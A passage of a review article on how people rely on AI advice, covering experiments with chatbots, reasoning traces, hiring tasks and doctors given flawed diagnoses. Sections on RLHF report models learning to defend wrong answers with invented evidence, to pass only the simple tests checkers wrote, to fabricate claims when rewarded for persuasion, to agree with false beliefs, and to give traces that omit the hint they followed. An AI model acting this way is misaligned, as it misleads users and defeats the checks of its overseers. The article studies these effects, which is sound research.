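This is positive whenever p is above 0.5, so anyone who thought the chatbot's answer was more likely right than wrong should have given it. In Study 2, people with AI and stakes reported an average confidence of 73.5. If we read these ratings as probabilities, most of their answers made sense given what they believed. People without stakes lost no money for a wrong answer, so they had no financial reason to decline.

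The same beliefs would also have made checking look less worthwhile. Participants worked online and could perhaps have looked for a picture from the film, though the researchers did not record whether anyone did. A right answer paid 20 cents more than a wrong one, so a search certain to settle the question was worth about 5 cents to someone 73.5% sure of their answer. The same search was worth 10 cents to someone who knew the chatbot was right only 11% of the time and had no better answer of their own, because they would otherwise have declined and earned nothing.

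The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence of over-reliance than the drop in how often people declined to answer. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given the chatbot's wrong answer when they would otherwise have been right. In Study 2 without stakes, this happened on at least 18 of every 100 questions. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people abandoned answers they knew or could have reached.

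But some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. The answer key accepted "a car" for Monica's vehicle, green, brown or blue for the turtle, and either red or white for the uniform. People without AI had an average confidence of only 29.6, so they can't have been sure of much. Someone who is only guessing can reasonably defer to an adviser who seems better informed, but someone who clearly remembered a red and white uniform and still typed "blue" relied too much on the chatbot. Participants gave no answer before seeing the advice, so the experiments cannot show how many gave up a guess and how many gave up a clear memory.

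### Measuring what people expected

To judge whether participants were sensible to defer to the chatbot, a researcher would need to have them answer each question and say how sure they were before they saw any advice. Participants would also need to estimate beforehand how likely the chatbot was to answer each question correctly, and be paid for accurate estimates. Those who thought the chatbot was less likely to be right than they were, but adopted its answer anyway, would be over-relying by their own standards. For everyone else, the researcher would still need to judge whether their expectation of the chatbot was reasonable.

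The confidence ratings in Study 2 can't replace this measure because participants gave them after reading the advice, whose fluent wording may have raised the ratings. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people stopped declining because they trusted the AI, because having an answer available made committing to it seem to have fewer drawbacks, or because fluent text kept them from noticing their doubts. If trust was the reason, many participants may have been delegating in good faith.

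An earlier experiment did ask people how accurate they expected the AI to be. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of an American television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants picked the one they thought was genuine, then saw an AI's choice and could switch to it. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and only some participants were told its accuracy. The 20% AI left participants less accurate than they had been alone, unless they were told how accurate it was. From participants' stated expectations, the researchers concluded that over-reliance on the 20% and 40% AIs came entirely from overestimating their accuracy. The 60% AI met people's expectations, and disclosing its accuracy hardly changed how much they relied on it.

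If the film study's participants behaved the same way, their main mistake was overestimating the chatbot. A notice that it got about one in ten such questions right would then have removed much of the effect. Repeating the study with such a notice would test this.

It is harder to say what expectation would have been reasonable. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, point out that when people do not know how a source produces its messages, probability theory gives no single correct answer for how far the messages should change their beliefs. In their experiment, 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21 and then saw an AI's verdict, which moved their estimates by only 7 percentage points on average. These people could weigh what they saw in the photographs against the AI's verdict, whereas many participants in the film study had no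 evidence of their own.

People get some warning from ordinary use that chatbots make mistakes. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81% of respondents said they had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, but a third of them said it happened rarely, and respondents on average rated chatbots' answers as moderately accurate. People can also expect too much of chatbots when no experimenter has manipulated their expectations. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people who read models' explanations of their answers to multiple-choice questions generally thought the models were more accurate than they were.

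### Logic questions from a law school test

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) did ask participants beforehand how well they expected the AI to do. They gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test and required them to send GPT-4o at least one message about each question. On average, participants expected GPT-4o to get 16.5 questions right by itself and thought they would get 11.6 right without it.

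Participants were right to expect the AI to do better than they could, though it got only 13.65 questions right on average. Those using it scored 13.0, compared with 9.45 for an earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without AI. Deferring to it was a good strategy, since copying every answer would have scored slightly higher than participants did. When describing how they had worked, 59% said they relied heavily on the chatbot, and this group also averaged 13.0.

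Participants then estimated their own scores at 16.5, about three and a half points too high (the researchers round this to four). Their estimate nearly matched the score they had expected the AI to get alone. They may have judged their own work mainly by how accurate they thought the chatbot was.

The second experiment does not support the claim that AI caused the error, though the title of Aalto University's press release about this research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, implies that it did. In that experiment, 245 people used AI and 207 did not, and the researchers promised both groups extra pay for accurate estimates of their scores.

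| Group | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People overestimated their scores by about the same amount with or without AI. In the first experiment, the AI users had looked more overconfident only when compared with the earlier sample. Other researchers had recruited that sample and had not paid participants for accurate estimates.

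Using AI also made no clear difference to how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues measured this by the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means no ability to tell them apart. The average was 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without. Among AI users, those who said they understood the technology better overestimated their scores slightly more (r = 0.20).

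GPT-4o is now an old model. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, reports that a newer model answered every question correctly on an official version of the same admission test. An expectation of 16.5 out of 20 would be too low for someone using such a model on questions like these.

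## Whether seeing the AI's reasoning helps people catch wrong answers

People who don't know how often a chatbot errs may still be able to judge a particular answer by reading the reasoning shown with it. This would be an easy check if it worked. One prediction is that people spot errors when they can see the reasoning, so they accept fewer wrong answers and at least as many right ones. The other is that people find answers more convincing when reasoning is shown, whatever its quality, so acceptance rises by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. An experiment has to report the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers to distinguish between these predictions.

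### Exam problems that participants could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested 125 people who had finished secondary school. The questions were mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the advanced entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. One was to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve most of the problems.

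Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, of which four were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers divided them into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The second also saw the full reasoning trace, the third a short summary of it, the fourth an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer, and the fifth arguments for and against the answer.

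| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Explanation defending the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People who saw only the answer judged 53.8% of answers correctly, compared with 60.4% for people who saw traces and for people who saw arguments for and against. These results do not support the paper's description of traces as "persuasive but not informative". The paper describes one-sided explanations the same way, and the description fits them better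 because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by much more.

The researchers' main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Participants saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so if R is the share of right answers they accepted and W the share of wrong ones, then

false trust = W ÷ (R + W)

The false trust rate was 47.3% (54.2 ÷ 114.6) for the answer alone and 41.9% (54.0 ÷ 129.0) for traces. According to the paper's introduction, traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, but in these figures all four kinds of explanation reduced it. Arguments for and against had the lowest rate, at 40.9%.

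Compared with traces, the two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about 7 points, so they made people more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This may be because an argument against an answer does not have to identify a real error. For the integral, which the AI got right, the arguments against its answer listed mistakes someone could have made, such as forgetting to halve the result. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by language models changed how plausible people thought an answer was, so such arguments can also lead readers to reject a right answer.

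All these differences are uncertain because each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements. If we treat the judgements as independent, the 95% range for the traces' effect on right answers is a gain of about 2 to 28 points. The range for the two-sided arguments' effect on wrong answers is from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 7. The true ranges are wider, since each person judged eight answers and half of the problems were the same for everyone.

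Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. When they said they could not solve it, those with traces judged 58.9% of answers correctly, the best result of any group on such problems, and those with the answer alone judged 46.7% correctly. When they said they knew the answer immediately, those with traces judged only 63.6% correctly, compared with 80.0% for those with the answer alone. These subgroups are even smaller, but their results do not suggest that traces did the most harm to people who knew the least.

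After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and their responses are the best evidence of persuasion. For traces, the counts can be reconstructed from the published percentages. When people called a trace helpful, they accepted most answers whether right (55 of 62) or wrong (43 of 51). When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones. However, the judgements may have partly shaped the ratings, since people who had just rejected an answer had a reason to call its trace unhelpful.

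### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most chatbot users see an explanation of the answer, sometimes with links, rather than a raw reasoning trace. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. An AI called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. The researchers had prepared its replies in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each reply included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

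| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong. As with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, many participants would probably have chosen the wrong answer without any AI.

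Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5, and Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Participants rated the explanations for right and wrong answers as almost equally good justifications (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7). When Theta was wrong, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time if it gave only its answer, but 28% of the time if it added an explanation. The explanation therefore discouraged a further check, although a follow-up question is not an independent check.

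Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is how a useful aid should work under the first prediction. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links and about 20% when there were no links. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful already. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which removed most of the benefit.

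Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its own answers. For example, it claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at roughly half. A reader could have caught this error by dividing the two numbers, without opening any source. Participants still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

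### Finding errors in the steps

People do much better when asked to look for a mistake in a short piece of reasoning. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. The solutions averaged about four steps and always ended with the right answer, but some contained a single error that the researchers had planted.

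With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of solutions that had none. They did much worse with the most popular format, in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out, identifying the faulty step 57.1% of the time and reporting an error in 19.2% of solutions that had none. Each figure is based on few judgements, but the results suggest that people may not prefer the format that helps them most.

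*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) found something similar with 80 people and school-level word problems, half of which the AI had solved incorrectly. Schröppel divided the reasoning into labelled steps that readers could check separately and linked each step to the ones it depended on. This format was about three times as long as ordinary step-by-step text, but participants found it more useful and easier to use. They judged 62% of the answers correctly with it and 68% with the ordinary text, a difference that was not statistically significant.

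Tests with easy questions may overstate how much seeing the AI's reasoning helps people on harder ones. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small test of ways to display reasoning traces, participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly from the plain trace, which the researchers attributed to the questions being easy to verify. Fok and Weld's account of explanations predicts that traces will help more on such questions, because a reader can check each step of a short sum but may be unable to judge the steps in a hard physics problem.

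Errors are harder to spot when the conclusion is a matter of opinion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one picture each of an everyday situation, with an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour described was morally acceptable. A model first wrote sound reasoning for each verdict. The researchers kept some of this reasoning unchanged and altered the rest by leaving out a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

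| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing a necessary step | 39.4% |
| Containing a contradiction | 69.0% |
| Containing an invented detail | 66.3% |

Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because the reader has to know what should be in the text, which is close to working out the argument alone. Park and colleagues also examined unaltered reasoning from six models and found that omissions, the errors people are worst at catching, were the most common fault.

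In Park and colleagues' study, confident wording such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that participants would report an error by an estimated 39% (a log-odds effect of −0.49). It did not measurably change how far they agreed with the verdict or how much they said they trusted the AI. Confidence did affect acceptance in *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in which 68 people checked simple facts with an AI whose reasoning sometimes ended with a sentence about how sure it was. They accepted 96% of answers when the AI expressed certainty, 91% when it said nothing about certainty and 84% when it expressed doubt. The results may differ because Sun and colleagues' participants saw an open statement of confidence, while Park and colleagues only changed words within the argument.

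Sun and colleagues also gave participants flawed reasoning, which lowered acceptance from 94% to 86%. This drop doesn't show that people catch wrong answers, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. In one of their examples, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast. In the flawed version of its reasoning, the AI places Miami in California, then says the city is on the Atlantic and still reaches the right conclusion. A reader who rejected the answer because of the California mistake would have noticed a real error but made the wrong decision. All of Lim and colleagues' solutions also reached correct answers, so their experiment measures how well people find faulty steps, not how well they reject wrong answers.

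### Longer traces and overconfidence

In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people ten questions in the style of the law school admission test that Fernandes had used in earlier work. The AI got five of them right. Participants had to consult the AI on every question before giving their own answer. One group saw only the AI's final answer, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

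| Shown to participants | Actual score out of 10 | Estimated score | Trust rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, answer on request | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

Participants in all three groups outscored the AI, so they did not simply copy it. The summary raised trust without improving scores. This is the cleanest comparison because GPT-5 produced the replies for both groups. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model, because GPT-5 does not show its complete reasoning. The researchers chose questions on which the two models scored equally, but the smaller model's explanations may have been less clear, and some people may not have pressed the button. The full-trace group's lower score therefore cannot be attributed to the traces alone.

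People with full traces overestimated their scores by 2.4 questions, compared with 1.7 for people who saw only the answer. All three groups gave similar estimates, but the full-trace group overestimated by more because their actual scores were lower. Traces also didn't help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The confidence measure from Fernandes's earlier experiments, where 0.5 is chance, averaged 0.59 with either the answer only or summaries, and 0.56 with full traces.

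The experiments' results differ most clearly on right answers. Traces helped participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment recognise correct answers, but summaries did not raise scores on the law school questions. The difference may be due to the tasks. A law school question contains everything needed to solve it, so a capable person can get it right without the AI's reasoning. The entrance-exam problems require specialist methods, and a trace may have shown participants enough of a method to recognise that it was appropriate. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), a hiring experiment, found that displaying the AI's reasoning raised agreement with it by about 4 points even when participants had relevant information the AI lacked.

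### Why wrong reasoning can persuade

One likely reason is that language models write fluently whether or not they are right, and when a text is easy to read, people tend to think that they understand it and that it is true. Fernandes and colleagues found that participants who saw reasoning enjoyed using the AI more, and that people who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores more. Trust did not have the same link to overestimation. The researchers attribute this pattern to fluency, but they measured enjoyment after the task and did not vary it, so people may have enjoyed the AI more because they felt successful.

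Arguing a point can also persuade people more than stating it. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, a conversation with an AI adviser changed people's answers much more often than a message that only gave the supposedly correct answer. When participants received no feedback, an adviser that always argued for wrong answers persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that always argued for right answers. Advisers were more persuasive when arguing for the truth only with participants who were already confident in their initial answer, and not with people who knew little about the subject.

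The other likely reason is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, this process rewards the model for producing them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect by comparing models before and after such training. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

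The researchers trained one version of the model on earlier readers' judgements of similar arguments and another on general ratings from a public website where users compare chatbots. Training raised the share of answers that readers approved by 6.0 and 9.4 points respectively, but barely improved accuracy. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for the first version and from 46.7% to 70.2% for the second. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue.

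A programming task gave a similar result. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests. In a pilot study, most people had written only a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After the model's training, the share of faulty programs that students approved rose by 18.3 percentage points. Some of these programs passed every test the students wrote, which suggests that a check can lose much of its value once a model has learned to pass it.

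Nobody had told these models to mislead anyone, which makes the result more worrying than a demonstration with a model made to deceive people. However, the models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the short time limits made checking difficult. Developers now also train many models on problems with known solutions, which rewards correct answers directly. The size of the effect in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to the effect in current chatbots.

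Later research has also found that making AI models more pleasing or persuasive can make them less accurate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which researchers trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they agreed with users' false beliefs more often. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive about politics tended to make their claims less accurate. The most effective method was telling the chatbot to use a lot of information, so readers who take many facts as a sign of reliability could be misled.

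*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), the most direct successor to Wen and colleagues' experiment, rewarded small models only for changing a listener's beliefs. On test cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, a model invented about one claim per conversation before training and more than six after 100 training steps. Developers of ordinary chatbots do not use such an extreme reward, but the experiment shows how quickly a model can learn to fabricate evidence when its training does not penalise falsehood.

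### What a trace can leave out

A reader may find no error in a model's reasoning trace and still not see what led the model to its answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Models often don't mention it, so the reader sees a plausible argument for the answer and no sign that the answer came from the hint.

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and valid if its steps are correct. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a faithful trace can still be incorrect. A trace can also be valid but unfaithful, as when a model chooses an answer for one reason and then justifies it with a different, correct argument.

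A model can give a correct answer with invalid reasoning steps even when it has no incentive to hide its reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on school mathematics problems using only valid reasoning. On the hardest test problems, 31.6% of the models' correct answers came with invalid reasoning traces. Other models, trained on traces with some of the words shuffled, were almost as accurate, but none of their traces passed verification. These results show that an invalid trace is weak evidence of a wrong answer, but not whether the traces were faithful to how the models reached their answers.

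If someone can verify every step of an AI's reasoning, it matters little whether that reasoning is faithful to how the model reached its answer. A valid derivation showing that an integral equals π²/4 − 2 proves the result however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more when the answer is a judgement, such as which job applicant to interview, because the stated reasons can't settle the question and may leave out the factor that decided the answer. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), Chen, Sritharan and colleagues asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find the errors in a trace. Many found such traces too long and repetitive to follow, and some checked the steps by searching the web or comparing them with what they already knew.

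## Hiring and medical decisions where the person has evidence the AI lacks

An argument can contain no errors and still lead to the wrong answer because it leaves out something only the reader knows. A manager who has interviewed a job applicant, or a doctor who has examined a patient, often has evidence that nobody gave to the AI. Going over the AI's steps won't reveal what is missing, so the person has to notice it and decide how much it should count against the advice.

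### A hiring task with a hidden score

Zenan Chen, Ruijiang Gao and Yingzhi Liang of the University of Texas at Dallas tested how well people do this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. They had 752 people act as hiring managers online. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A logistic model decided which candidates got the job by turning a weighted sum of these scores into a probability. One extra point multiplied the odds of success by about 2.7 for education (weight 1), 3.3 for experience (weight 1.2) and 4.5 for personality fit (weight 1.5).

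For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw only education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI could not. Participants and the AI had learned from the outcomes of the same ten earlier candidates. The researchers weighted the three factors so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the personality score and less accurate than people with it. A sensible participant would therefore defer to the AI often in the first half and overrule it more in the second.

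Participants decided on each candidate alone, saw the AI's advice, then decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a brief argument for it, and a third saw three arguments. In one example, the AI advised against a candidate with a 1 for education and a 3 for experience, because an earlier candidate with the same experience and a 4 for education had not got the job. That inference was reasonable given the information the AI had, but two of the ten earlier candidates had identical scores for education and experience and only one got the job, so those scores could not fully explain the decisions.

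| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first half | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, second half | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained in the second half | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups used the new evidence. They agreed with the AI less often and made better decisions. But people who saw reasoning changed their behaviour less, and one argument affected agreement about as much as three.

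The effect is smaller than the phrase "crowding out" in the paper's title suggests. From the first half to the second, people who saw extensive reasoning improved their accuracy 82% as much as people who did not. The 3.2-point difference is about two thirds of one candidate in 20, or five cents in pay. Even this may overstate the harm. Chen, Gao and Liang report that reasoning modestly raised accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was wise, and this left less room for improvement. The four-point difference in second-half agreement with the AI is more direct evidence that people deferred too much, although some of that agreement was with correct advice.

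One common explanation for deference is anchoring, in which people who see the AI's advice first start from it and adjust too little. In this experiment, participants had already committed to an answer before the advice appeared, so any anchor was probably their own answer, which would have made them less likely to switch. All three groups also saw a recommendation, so anchoring to it cannot alone explain why the groups shown reasoning agreed more. The researchers conclude that their design rules out anchoring, but it only weakens that explanation, since an argument about education and experience could still have drawn people's attention back to those two scores just before the final decision.

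The experiment also made private evidence easier to use well than it is in real life. The personality score was a number with a fixed, strong connection to the outcome, and the researchers trained participants to use it. A real manager's impression from an interview may predict very little, and a manager who overrules the AI because of it may be making a larger mistake than one who defers to the AI.

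### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Chen, Gao and Liang suggested that experts might be better at resisting the AI because they are confident in their own knowledge, or worse if it uses their field's jargon. Trials with doctors give some evidence on this, but most used written cases, where the doctors had professional knowledge but no patient to examine.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

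Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning at 84.9% on average in the group given advice without errors and 73.3% in the group given some advice with errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% range of 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

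Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results show that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have had such training, but not whether the training helps. Doctors who received flawed advice did worse than doctors who received good advice. Because the trial had no group without AI, it does not show whether they also did worse than they would have alone.

Information about the AI's accuracy did help in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). In it, 72 AI-trained doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations they all received contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic-light colour and a rating for each recommendation, produced by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points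 higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show which part of the information mattered. The ratings may also work less well in practice, because the three models only had to spot errors that researchers had inserted, and other models may share the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself.

Experience seems to protect doctors, but how much varies greatly. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians with an AI that diagnosed skin conditions. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, reports in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that explanations written by a language model raised the public's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Medical students, who took the same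 test, followed wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu argues that an expert can check the AI's output against existing knowledge, while for a beginner the AI's explanation may become part of the evidence.

Both the public and the physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view, and the effect on physicians was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. Chen, Gao and Liang removed this influence by having people decide alone first. The AI's reasoning still swayed their participants slightly, so deciding first seems to reduce deference without eliminating it.

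The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying what the image shows. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

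| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and knew how to read it, so their case shows people under-using their own evidence much more clearly than the hiring task does. Ten correct suggestions in a row had given them some reason to trust the product, but not enough to set aside what they could see. The product gave only a category, with no argument, so this kind of deference doesn't require fluent reasoning from the AI.

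### Harm at ordinary error rates

Trials with planted errors measure how doctors respond when an AI gives a wrong answer. The harm in practice also depends on how often the AI is wrong, and researchers who plant errors in half the cases have chosen a very high rate.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial that left the AI's errors unaltered. Pathologists made 5,264 readings with a specialised image model, which was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). Using the AI made the diagnosis worse in 32 readings (0.6%) and improved it in more. The researchers counted only 12 readings as strict cases of a pathologist adopting the model's error. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of the AI's responses, such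 as a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not mention. Cardiologists working with the AI caught most of these and made fewer errors overall.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 written questions alone, then saw answers from CORA, an AI that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links to its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, physicians changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

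Chanda and colleagues used Schemmer and colleagues' two measures, and found that both depended heavily on what the doctors thought of the sources.

| Doctor's view of the sources | Switched to right advice when wrong | Resisted wrong advice when right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
| None supports the answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

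The bottom right figure is reassuring, but the one above it shows that when doctors thought a source backed CORA's wrong answer, they gave up a correct answer 15 times out of 23. The sources did not necessarily cause the change, because some doctors may have seen a source as more supportive than it was after CORA's answer had already partly persuaded them.

Deferring to CORA was still a good policy. The table covers 144 decisions in which the doctor thought a source supported CORA's answer, and either the doctor or CORA was right, but not both. CORA was right in 121 of these, or 84%. Even when no source seemed to support its answer, CORA was right in 50 of 75. Based on the published counts, a doctor who copied every answer would have got 644 of the 736 right, or 87.5%, which is more than the doctors got by adding their own judgement. Despite the paper's title, they lost more by rejecting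 good advice than by accepting bad advice. They could not have known this in advance, and the questions were written, so no doctor had extra evidence from seeing the patient.

### When the AI is more accurate than the doctor

The gap between AI and doctors can be far wider than this. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science*, of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The system worked through 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, asking questions and ordering tests one step at a time, and correctly diagnosed 83% of them. General practitioners and general internists got 36% right with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

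With a gap like this, a doctor who follows the AI and turns out to be wrong has not necessarily relied on it too much. Suppose the AI and the doctor disagree and one of them is right. If a is the AI's accuracy, h is the doctor's, and the two make their errors independently, then

odds that the AI is the one who is right = [a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [h ÷ (1 − h)]

For the hard cases, the odds are (0.83 ÷ 0.17) ÷ (0.36 ÷ 0.64), or about 8.7 to 1, a probability of 90%. For the emergency cases, the probability is 82%. The independence assumption is rough, but a generalist who routinely prefers their own diagnosis in such disagreements will usually be wrong. By Fok and Weld's strategy standard, that doctor is the one making the mistake.

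In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 and found no significant improvement in their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources. Medical Economics reports on a *JAMA* essay that generalizes from such results, arguing that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together, so a doctor's supervision might make care worse.

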